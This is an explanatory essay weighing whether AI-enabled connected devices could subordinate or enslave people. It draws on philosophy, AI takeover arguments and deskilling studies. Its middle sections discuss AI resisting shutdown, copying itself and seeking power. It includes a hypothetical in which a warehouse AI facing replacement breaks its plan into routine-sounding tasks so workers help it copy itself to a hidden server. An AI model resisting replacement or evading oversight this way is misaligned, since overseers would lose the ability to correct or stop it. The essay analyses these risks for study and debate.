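# Could AI-enabled connected devices enslave or subordinate people? The arguments for and against

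## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects with sensors, computing and a network connection, many of which can also act on their surroundings. Each of these objects, from a light bulb to a car, is a connected device. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1980s. Roux (2023), in *Do Children Dream of Connected Watches?*, notes that they first meant it for communication between machines, but that its greatest commercial success has been in consumer goods such as watches, thermostats, cameras and door locks. Many of these goods now contain artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers fear that networks of intelligent devices could come to rule the people who use them, and a few describe this as slavery. Sceptics reply that devices such as thermostats do not rule anyone. Part of the disagreement is about the word "slavery", which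 has been used for situations as different as checking a phone too often and being unable to leave a locked room.

### How a connected device works

In a connected home heating system, a sensor measures the air temperature, say once a minute, and sends the reading by radio over the home network to a controller. The controller may be a chip in the thermostat, a hub in a cupboard, or a server that the manufacturer runs in another country. Its software compares the reading with the temperature the household wants, works out a command, and sends it over the network to an actuator, the part of a device that changes something physical. Here, the actuator is a switch on the boiler or a motor on a radiator valve. The room warms up, the sensor sends a higher reading, and the cycle begins again. A connected lock or a factory pump runs on the same loop with different parts.

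The dispute about control concerns the middle step, where software turns a reading into a command. The oldest systems use a fixed rule. For example, a thermostat with a target of 20 degrees and a margin of half a degree turns the boiler on below 19.5, turns it off above 20.5, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Anyone who knows the rule and whether the boiler is already running can predict from the temperature what it will do.

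A learned model replaces part of the rule with an estimate from past data. Roux distinguishes devices that only carry out remote requests from those that use machine learning to adapt to their user's behaviour. A learning thermostat records when people get up, when the house empties and how fast the rooms cool, and uses these records to set the target temperature. The household can still turn the dial, but the model may treat that turn as one more piece of data, and the residents may have no way to find out why the house was at 18 degrees on Tuesday.

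The newest arrangement uses an AI agent as an intermediary. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, which may include connected devices. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a very simple forerunner. The researchers wrote the target, current and surrounding temperatures into a text prompt, and a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) returned the share of time the heater should run and whether the fan should be on. In more elaborate versions, the model could consult a database of past readings or try several settings on a predictive model before choosing one. To make the system use its fan less, the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt.

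An agent can also fill in details that the user left out. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025), a prototype running on simulated devices supplied such details, including lamp brightness and peak hours. This is convenient, but it moves a small decision from the resident to the software. Designers try to limit such moves. The instructions in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home agents, require the model to act at once if a request has only one possible meaning and to ask a question if it has several. The model also must not assume that a command covers every device of the same type unless the user says so. *ThermoLLM* (2026) sets a stricter limit on a language model that controls the heating and cooling of a simulated building. The model plans five steps ahead, but only the first step takes effect. Fixed fallback rules take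 over if a setting falls outside the permitted range or the connection to the model fails.

Several parties can override the decision, and they may disagree with one another. The resident can turn the dial or cut the power at the fuse box. The account holder can change the settings from an app, and the manufacturer can change the software through an update. Under some contracts, an energy supplier can turn the heating down at busy hours. An intruder with a stolen password can do whatever the account holder can. Roux mentions people who harass their partners by turning on connected speakers and lights during the night, a case of the account holder overriding the person in the room.

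It also matters where the software runs. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) includes open-source models because they can manage a home during an outage without an internet connection. A household with such a model depends less on a distant company, but it can no longer stop the agent by unplugging the router. It can still do so by cutting the power at the fuse box.

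### The claim in its clearest form

The clearest statement of the fear is *On freedom and slavery when using a smart device* (Gorbacheva and Pestunov, 2024), a two-page opinion column in *AI & Society*. It contrasts a scenario of "freedom" with one of "slavery", which arises when someone has grown up without learning to see the device as the secondary controller, that is, as second to a human being. The column allows for ways out of this slavery and concludes that people, not devices, are responsible for the outcome.

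This condition does not require an intelligent machine. Suppose two households have the same thermostat. In one, the residents treat the programmed temperature as a suggestion and change it when they feel cold. In the other, a child grows up believing that the system decides the temperature, and as an adult puts on a coat indoors without thinking to change the setting. Both households can override the thermostat in the same way, but only the second resident is in the position that Gorbacheva and Pestunov describe. A fixed rule from the 1980s could have put them there as easily as an AI agent.

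That makes the claim more plausible than the popular picture of a machine revolt, because it doesn't require a machine with plans of its own. It also weakens the claim, because the resident in the coat could learn about the dial in a minute. A two-page column cannot establish how many people grow up this way, and the evidence would have to come more from studies of families and schools than from engineering. It is also unclear whether "slavery" is the right name for the resident's condition, since nobody has forced them to do anything.

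### Enslavement, domination, subordination and dependence

Enslavement means keeping people under someone else's command, by force or by making it impossible for them to leave, and using them for purposes that are not their own. The resident in the coat is far from enslaved in this sense. An employer would be enslaving workers with the help of connected devices if it shut them in a dormitory with networked locks, tracked them by ankle bracelet and marched them to work each morning.

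Dependence is much weaker and need not involve a master. A person depends on something if they would lose a lot by doing without it. Someone with diabetes may depend on a connected insulin pump for their life, but the pump does not give them orders or use them for anything. A system's exit cost is what a person would lose by switching it off, replacing it or refusing it. Giving up the pump could cause a medical emergency, while giving up a connected light bulb only means buying an ordinary one.

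Subordination lies between these two. It is an ongoing relation in which one party's decisions regularly prevail over another's. Roux gives the example of a cooking robot. If the cook follows their own recipe and sets the cooking time, the human directs and the robot executes. If the cook follows the robot's recipe step by step and comes when it beeps, the roles are reversed. Doing this for one evening is only a convenience, but a cook who does it every day and never departs from the instructions is subordinate to the robot's program in the kitchen, though still free to leave.

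To explain why people comply, Roux draws on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between power and domination. Weber defines power as any chance of imposing one's will within a social relationship, even against resistance and whatever the basis for that chance. Domination, a narrower concept, is the chance that particular people will obey a particular command. A connected camera gives a parent more power over a child by supplying information. It may also increase the parent's domination, since a child who knows about the camera is more likely to obey.

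Roux then considers the device's own hold over its user, which depends on what the device does. A connected feeding bowl only carries out instructions, dispensing the amounts of cat food that its owner has programmed. A watch that counts steps, sends alerts and recommends a walk has more influence. Roux calls this influence authority, because it works through trust and with almost no coercion. The user's trust in the watch rests on three beliefs: that it provides reliable information they could not get alone, that this information bears on what really determines their health or sleep, and that mastering these factors is desirable or even a duty. The watch's authority weakens if the user gives up any of these beliefs.

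Roux reaches this conclusion by generalising from a handful of devices, without measuring how often people obey them. A trial cited in the same paper is evidence against a strong reading of the conclusion, because people who used wearable technology to lose weight did worse than people who went without it. If a watch's advice produces less of the intended result, the watch has little control over its wearer, though it may still make the wearer anxious. Roux also holds that the device lacks the material means to constrain its user. That is true of a watch or a bathroom scale, but less true of anything with a strong actuator, since a lock can keep a person in and a heating system can leave a house cold, whoever gave the command.

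The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word domination in a different sense, which is more useful for connected devices. Pettit writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) that people are dominated when someone can interfere in their lives more or less at will and with impunity, whether or not that person ever does. Weber's domination requires a likelihood of obedience, and a settled pattern of obedience is a form of subordination, whereas Pettit's can exist before anyone has given an order. Suppose a landlord keeps the administrator password to a tenant's thermostat and door lock, has never touched either, and answers to no one for their use. The tenant is warm and comes and goes freely, but is still dominated in Pettit's sense because the landlord could interfere at any time. A later version of the encyclopedia's *Republicanism* gives the standard illustration,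 a slave whose kindly master doesn't interfere but could start at any time.

Pettit holds that people are free when no one else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", where arbitrary means not controlled by the person affected. Some powers over a person are therefore not domination. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but only on terms that she set and controls. Similarly, an app that locks a phone at ten each night on its owner's instructions involves no domination. The owner would be dominated if an employer had installed the same app and the owner had no say.

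On the standard view among Pettit's followers, a thermostat cannot dominate a tenant, because only agents can dominate, and an agent must be able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) adds that weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically. The same applies to a fixed rule in a boiler. It is harder to say whether an AI agent meets the standard, but philosophers who think that social structures and norms can dominate would not need to settle that question. They point to warehouses where an algorithm assigns the work and cuts the hours of those who fall behind, and where workers typically cannot contest the result. Followers of the standard view would reply that the company that installed the algorithm is what dominates the workers. The disagreement matters in practice because it determines whom the workers should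 complain about.

The same encyclopedia entry describes the philosophical idea closest to Gorbacheva and Pestunov's condition. Michael Thompson, a political theorist, uses the term "constitutive domination" for cases in which a community's norms and institutions shape people to accept power over them as legitimate. Such people do not contest their position because they see no reason to. If Thompson is right, the fact that the resident in the coat could easily turn the dial is less reassuring than it looks. But Thompson is describing whole social orders that benefit somebody, and an unused thermostat dial fits that description only if someone gains from its going unused.

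### Two kinds of harm

Engagement-driven harm is harm from a system that works as its maker intended, by maximising use, attention or spending. An example is a watch that keeps its wearer awake with reminders because reminders increase use.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system when they want to. A small example would be a heating agent that kept running after the residents, the manufacturer and an electrician had all tried to stop it.

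The language of slavery makes it easy to confuse the two harms. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* warns that recommendations, nudges and addiction could reduce a free person to "a unit of consumption awaiting satiation", and likens voluntarily choosing such a future to selling oneself into slavery. This is a serious moral complaint, but a company that profits from a nudge can normally still withdraw it, and whether someone can do so is one of the tests that distinguish the two harms.

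Specialists disagree on how bad or how lasting a loss of control must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not rule out recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. Deviations, at the bottom, cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded losses of control, in the middle, do great damage and are hard but possible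 to contain. Strict loss of control, at the top, is permanent and comparable in severity to human extinction. A faulty agent that left a street without heating for a night would be a deviation. Writers who fear enslavement by devices have something much higher on the scale in mind, so such an example gives them little support.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in the ways one wants. Discussions often assume that the first leads to the second without explaining how. The loss of influence can also come first. For example, a town's residents might still be able to switch off every device in the town but no longer have a part in the important decisions.

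### Where the idea comes from

The fear is much older than connected devices. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, used the pocket watch to show how they shrink as they develop, and predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them. The letter is half comic (Butler looks forward to the courtship of steam engines), but it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If this is impossible, Butler adds, the servitude has already begun and people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the computing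 pioneer Alan Turing cited the one time he mentioned loss of control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Later versions of the idea included networks. For instance, the 2010 talk *The Technological Singularity*, by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, imagined a "Digital Gaia" of sensors, effectors and logic embedded in everything people make. By 2015 the question had reached a general audience. In *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute asked whether self-programming computers would "send out hostile orders to the chips" in everyday objects. Balkam offered no mechanism for this, and ended by hoping that connected machines might instead bring an evolutionary leap, if people could solve the problems of privacy,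 security and trust.

### Three versions and a sceptical answer

Butler's letter mixes two claims. The first is that machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world". In its modern form, AI systems acting through connected devices take control, pursuing their own ends and preventing people from stopping them. The second is that people are making themselves subservient by their own daily choices. Today's version is that people hand over control one convenient decision at a time, until they no longer can or no longer care to take it back. Gorbacheva and Pestunov's scenario falls under this second claim.

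Butler also wrote that more men were daily "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, without saying who bound them. In 1886 a writer in the *Journal of United Labor*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blamed the owners. The writer complained that the tools of labour were "the exclusive property of the privileged few", so a worker could not produce anything without taking on a master. In the remaining version of the claim, the owners and operators of connected devices similarly rule people through them. The devices need only enough intelligence to follow their owners' instructions, and Pettit's landlord problem arises at the scale of a company or a state.

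Sceptics reject all three. They say that connected devices are tools with narrow functions and frequent faults, that people can switch them off or do without them, and that law and competition restrain sellers. They accept that devices do real harm, but they consider that harm ordinary and think it is inaccurate to call it slavery.

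## The case that connected devices could take control themselves

Butler's letter predicted that machines would become supreme but gave little idea of how they would resist a determined owner. Modern writers who take the prospect seriously have a more definite argument. Applied to connected devices, it has five premises:

1. Capability: some AI system can make and carry out long plans in the real world, at least as well as people can.
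2. Unintended goals: the system pursues a goal that its makers and users did not intend.
3. Incentive: power and continued operation help with that goal, so the system seeks both.
4. Reach: through sensors and actuators, the system can observe people and change their physical surroundings.
5. Persistence: people who notice the problem cannot remove the system from the machines it runs on or the devices it commands.

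A system is goal-driven, in the sense Bales (2024) uses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, if it selects actions because they promote some outcome. It need not have feelings. If all five premises are true, people have lost control of the system, but the system does not necessarily rule them, since an AI that nobody can stop might have no goal that involves giving people orders.

Capability, unintended goals and incentive concern AI in general. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument, set out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), does not mention devices. He argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the intended goals will be much harder than building misaligned ones (agents with unintended goals) that still look attractive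 to deploy. He expects some of the misaligned agents to seek power over people, and the problem to grow until humanity is disempowered, which would be a catastrophe. An AI could in principle gain this power through money, persuasion and stolen passwords, rather than through connected devices.

Connected devices mainly extend an AI system's reach. A system that can only send messages has to persuade somebody to lock a door, whereas one with access to a connected lock can do it directly. The devices also help a system persist, though less than one might expect. The chip in a light bulb is far too small to run a capable AI model, so most household devices could serve only as footholds from which a system regains access after people have removed it elsewhere. Larger computers could hold a full copy, and researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can spread by copying themselves to such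 machines.

### A network that wakes up, or an AI that uses the network

In one form of the argument, the network itself becomes an agent. Vinge's essay in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, lists five routes to an intelligence greater than ours. One is Digital Gaia, which Vinge describes as a network of embedded microprocessors effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In another, people and their computer networks become superhuman together, and Vinge thought people might still dispute whether anything had happened. Digital Gaia would probably be harder to deny because daily life would become so strange that, in his words, "reality itself would wake up". Two years later he called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path".

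Vinge did not explain how billions of small processors would come to share an aim. The essay's account of a sudden transformation, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, describes an AI spreading from a laboratory through a network, rather than the network itself becoming intelligent. A research group tries variations on a theory, one experiment works, and the world changes within hours. Vinge compares this to the Slammer worm, a malicious program known for spreading quickly.

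Another contributor to the issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had looked for signs of such an awakening. At a conference in 2007, he asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, probably the largest in the world at the time. Norvig said it had not. One company's answer from 2007 is weak evidence about today's networks, but the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi give a reason in the same issue for expecting that answer. A camera chip has a million light sensors, each working independently, and together they are no smarter than one. Koch and Tononi are writing about consciousness, which a takeover would not require, but their example also applies to goals, since a million thermostats that each keep their own room at 20 degrees have no joint plan.

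More recent work describes a mechanism that Vinge's essay lacked. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. The agents might divide up work like a company's staff or respond to prices like traders, and together they could do things that none of them can do alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to the step from AGI to superintelligence. It draws on a theory of group agency that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List, and suggests that a fully automated corporation might have beliefs and motives different from those of the agents inside it.

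This makes a waking network less mysterious, but the patchwork is made up of AI agents, and a light bulb cannot negotiate or delegate. A household with forty connected bulbs and no agent has nothing that could join the patchwork, whereas an energy agent that bargains with the electricity supplier's agent could. The scenario therefore becomes more plausible as the number of agents grows, and the number of devices matters much less.

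In the other form, a capable AI already exists and uses the network to sense and act. A traditional definition of a robot is a machine that senses, thinks and acts. The Internet of Things fits this definition because it has sensors, software and actuators, even though it has no single body. At present it is more like many separate robots, because rival companies run the software and many of their products can't work together. To use them all, an AI would have to gain access one manufacturer or household at a time, through permissions, stolen passwords or software flaws.

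That is a practical obstacle, but this form still needs fewer assumptions than Digital Gaia, which requires the five premises and also some process that turns scattered parts into one agent with one goal. An AI that merely uses the network already has a goal, from its training or a user's instructions, and people are already giving agents access to homes and workplaces because it is convenient. The rest of the argument is therefore easier to assess for such an AI.

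### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic defence of the incentive premise in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he rejected the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, illustrates the point with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

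*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a talk from Self-Aware Systems, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however engineers have built it. The talk argues that a chess robot, for example, would have strong reason to improve its own software, because it would then play better in every later game. A careless change might alter its goal, so it would also have reason to state the goal precisely and protect it. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess. It would also try to avoid being switched off, because it could no longer play. It would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, so it would try to acquire more of them, with no built-in concern for whom this hurts.

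The off-switch argument, which *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states briefly, assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expects consistency because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting money and energy on each lap. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would remove such loops. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also assumes consistency but doubts that optimisation must produce it.

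*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems in Utrecht, objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the space of options its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves. Pulling out the plug isn't a chess move, so the program cannot plan against it, however much computing power it has. This is true of ordinary chess programs and of thermostats with a fixed rule, but the post also raises the question of programs with a wider search space. An AI agent with access to a household's email, bank account and door locks has such a space, and its options include actions that affect the people who might switch it off. Connecting more devices to an agent therefore extends what it can do and also removes one reason for thinking that it cannot have an incentive to prevent being switched off.

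*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument about resources. Its model divides the world into n regions and scores the state of each one separately, so the agent's total score is U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region, and the agent can extract at least as many resources from it as the extraction uses, just as a solar panel can generate the energy that went into making it. Extracting the resources cannot lower the total score, and it raises the score if the agent can put them to good use in another region. The agent will trade with the inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

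Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the proof is easy. The result depends heavily on the agent's indifference to the region where people live, although they add that an agent that places some value on that region may still interfere with it. We cannot learn from the model whether real AI systems will be indifferent in this way.

Tarsney asks how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. An agent counts as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the more powerful position. However, many positions cannot be ranked against each other, because neither gives more power to every agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving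 the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that would be delighted with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth should rule out the tenth. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise its chance, because this gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. The prediction is much weaker when many parties compete and seeking power is risky. Today's connected devices fit the second case because they have many owners and suppliers. The incentive premise would be strongest if a single AI system came close to being able to command most of these devices.

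### How badly would the goals have to go wrong?

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that agents will necessarily seek it for that reason. Money would be useful to Thorstad, who would still not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The takeover argument needs agents that would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and a slight misalignment would not produce them. For example, an AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal but would threaten nobody. To be dangerous on that scale, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything.

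AI agents have developed unintended goals in experiments. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A third learned to harvest trees in thick forest, but in new surroundings it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest. Thorstad replies that many of these agents were very simple and that none came close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

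Thorstad also expects language models to do better because they understand moral reasons. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is some evidence that a badly worded instruction need not lead to disaster. It is weak evidence about goals because, as Thorstad grants, a system that intended to disempower people would have reason to hide it. Records of what AI agents do during long tasks are a better test of their goals than their answers to questions.

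### From an AI's power to power over people

Bales begins roughly where the five premises end, with a future in which AI systems surpass people at many tasks and perhaps outnumber them, because manufacturers have built them into phones, computers, televisions and cars. Bales then assumes that these systems gain a great deal of power and asks whether people must lose power as a result.

Whether an AI's power would subordinate people depends on the kind of power. Power to do things can grow without anyone losing out. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and many other people become healthier and more able to live as they wish. Power over others, however, requires someone to be subject to it. Omohundro's argument concerns power to do things, so it does not directly show that people would end up under an AI's command. Tarsney illustrates the distinction with friends ordering pizza who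 are so deferential that they would accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each of them has complete power over the order, and nobody is worse off for it. But when parties want different things and refuse to give way, one party's power does limit another's.

Bales sees two reasons why an AI might seek power over people as a means to its other goals. It could use their physical and mental labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Only the use of their labour gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working under its command, since it could remove a threat without enslaving anyone. Tarsney mentions both enslaving people and wiping them out as ways an AI might protect its power, and Bales points out that it might be enough to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

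How strongly an AI would coerce people depends on the scope of its goal. Bales contrasts a system whose goal is to advise on a single share trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no end date. The first has little use for anyone's labour, while the second would gain from every extra hour of work it could extract and might treat even slight interference as a threat. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

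The AI's abilities would also have to fall within what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI that is too weak cannot establish power over people, while one that is strong enough to do so may have nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from them. There may be no level of ability at which ruling people is both possible and worthwhile. Force would also have to work better than trade. An AI that attacked people would invite retaliation, and its victims could call on the AI systems that still supported them. Hiring people might be cheaper and safer. Economic pressure can still give one party power over another, but paid workers who are free to leave are not enslaved.

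An AI could also harm people without giving them orders. If it kept acquiring land, energy and materials without limit, it might leave them too little to live on, whether or not their labour was useful to it. Bales calls this incapacitation. It could be much worse than subordination, but it differs from what the word "slavery" suggests.

The paper ends with ten claims that bear on the case, though not all of them have to be true. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if the strongest claims hold, but finds the existing arguments for them speculative. Bales also thinks one should be sceptical of apocalyptic predictions and extreme views of AI progress without strong evidence. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because the argument has weaknesses and partly because people will act to reduce the risk. AI has advanced quickly enough since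 2024 to make doubts about its capabilities less reassuring, but that progress largely leaves in place the doubts about scope and about whether using force would be worthwhile.

### Why an AI might need human hands

An AI able to overpower people might still have a use for human workers, even if robots seem better suited to the work, because robots might arrive too late. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a reason for such a delay in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. It considers how physical production might grow once AI can do most mental work. Software spreads much faster than machinery. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to build millions of them. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Human workers already exist,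 and many carry a phone with a camera and a microphone.

Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect AI systems to direct human labour before factories run entirely on robots. Workers would wear sensors, and AI systems would monitor them, advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best would roughly double output, running firms better would triple it, and moving people from desk jobs to manual work would double it again. These factors multiply to twelve, which they round to ten. They base the factors on present differences in wages and productivity, not on any trial of AI direction on this scale, and say they are unsure of them. They also warn that achieving such gains might reduce people's freedom.

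Their paper describes a period in which AI could be better than people at planning and still need them to carry out the plans, which is close to what Bales's Goldilocks zone requires. It does not predict that workers will be enslaved, and it allows that wages for physical work might rise. Vinge suggested that the need for people could be more permanent, because some deficiencies of machines may never be cured. He added that even independent machines might keep humans around as the "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster, though that would hardly require directing people's work every day.

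An AI system could control equipment through a person, much as a connected heating system controls it through a motorized valve, using sensors to check the result of each action. For example, a worker in a refrigerated warehouse might wear an earpiece and a helmet camera. When the camera shows a row of valves, an AI model identifies the one for the third cooling unit, and the worker hears an instruction to give it a quarter turn to the left. A pressure sensor in the pipe registers the change, and the system gives the worker the next job.

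When an AI model directs the workers in a cold-storage warehouse, the arrangement is ordinarily at most subordination at work. The employer chose the software, a supervisor can turn it off, and the workers can resign. But suppose the model's training has left it with the goal of keeping the warehouse cold under its own management, and the owner plans to replace it next month. The model cannot carry anything, but forty workers move things when it tells them to. One takes a spare server to a storeroom, another plugs it in, and a third changes the code on the storeroom's connected lock. The model then copies itself to the server. Each instruction sounds like routine maintenance, and no worker sees more than a small part of the plan.

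This story includes all five premises. Persistence is the weakest, because the plan fails as soon as somebody mentions the server to the supervisor. The workers served a purpose none of them chose, but they were not slaves, because they were paid and went home afterwards. To enslave them, the AI would also have to stop them from leaving, perhaps by controlling the doors and withholding their pay, and keep doing so against opposition from the police and the workers' families.

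The workers also have some leverage, because until robots can run the warehouse, the workers could stop it by all taking out their earpieces. One worker acting alone has less. Davidson and Hadshar note that AI direction could make workers more interchangeable, so a newcomer with the same earpiece might replace anyone who refused an instruction. Once robots could run the warehouse, a strike would no longer stop it, but the AI would also no longer need to command the workers.

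## The case that people would hand over control step by step

In the second version of the claim, people hand over control themselves, one task at a time and for good reasons, and later find that taking it back would require sacrifices they are unwilling to make. Unlike the warehouse scenario, this does not require an AI to have a goal its makers did not intend or to hide a plan from forty people.

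A device saves its owner effort, so the owner delegates a task to it. People who stop doing a task get worse at it and pay less attention to it, which makes it harder for the owner to leave the system. That difficulty gives the owner a reason to delegate the next task to the same system, and the cycle repeats.

Most people could give an example of each step, but the loop could still stop before people hand over everything. Suppose that every ten tasks a household delegates lead it to delegate five more, those five lead to two or three more, and so on. The total settles at about twenty, and the household keeps the rest. If every ten lead to ten or more, the process continues until nothing is left to delegate. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strongly each step leads to the next, and whether anything weakens that effect.

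### One household over ten years

A hypothetical couple could hand over control of their home in stages. In the first year they buy a learning thermostat and keep the old one in a drawer, so they could switch back within an hour. In the second year they add a connected lock and two cameras. In the third they get an AI agent to run everything, and also let it reorder groceries and switch electricity tariffs. It does this well, so their bills fall and neither of them misses comparing tariffs. By the fifth year neither knows what a unit of electricity costs or how warm the house is at night, so neither would notice if the agent chose badly.

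In the sixth year the boiler fails, and the family replaces it with a heat pump that takes its settings from the agent and has no dial on the wall. The energy supplier offers its cheapest tariff only to homes that let software control when the heating runs. In the seventh year the mother's father, whose memory is failing, moves in. The agent monitors the doors at night and reminds him to take his pills, so his daughter goes back to full-time work.

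In the eighth year the company that runs the agent doubles its subscription, and the family considers leaving. They would need new controls and a new lock (say £3,000), their electricity would cost £600 a year more, and somebody would have to stay at home with the old man, so they pay the higher subscription. They are still allowed to leave, and the fuse box still works, but refusal stopped being practical in the seventh year, when the old man's safety and someone's job came to depend on the system. The family did not notice because that year they were deciding how to look after him. By the tenth year the girl is sixteen and has never set a heating timer, which puts her close to the condition that Gorbacheva and Pestunov call slavery.

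Lost skill adds very little to the difficulty of leaving the system, since either parent could relearn the tariffs in a weekend. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the equipment, the contracts and the grandfather's needs. Evidence that people lose skills therefore supports only one part of the loop, and in a home it may be one of the less important parts. Lost attention probably matters more, since parents who still kept track of the heating might have asked for a dial when the boiler failed.

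### Do people lose skills they delegate?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined how doctors performed without the software once they were used to having it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the design and the figures. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95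 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop for doctors with long experience, but lost skill may not be the cause. The study was not randomized, so the season or a different mix of patients could have caused some of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived and busier doctors may miss more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial, in which researchers can plan comparisons in advance, with doctors at different levels of experience.

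Even if lost skill explains the entire Polish result, it is weak evidence about homes. Spotting an adenoma is a difficult skill that doctors keep up through constant practice, and a decline of a fifth matters to patients. Choosing a bedroom temperature is easy, and a household that gets it wrong finds out the same night. The study did not follow the doctors for long enough to show whether the skill came back. Most importantly for the loop, it did not test whether doctors whose skill had declined went on to rely more on the software, and all of them could still do the examination without it.

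*Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (Danaher, 2018) describes an experiment in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues had two groups solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. One group used software that showed which moves were allowed, and the other worked without prompts. The prompted group was faster at first, but the unprompted group later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months. This suggests that help can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place.

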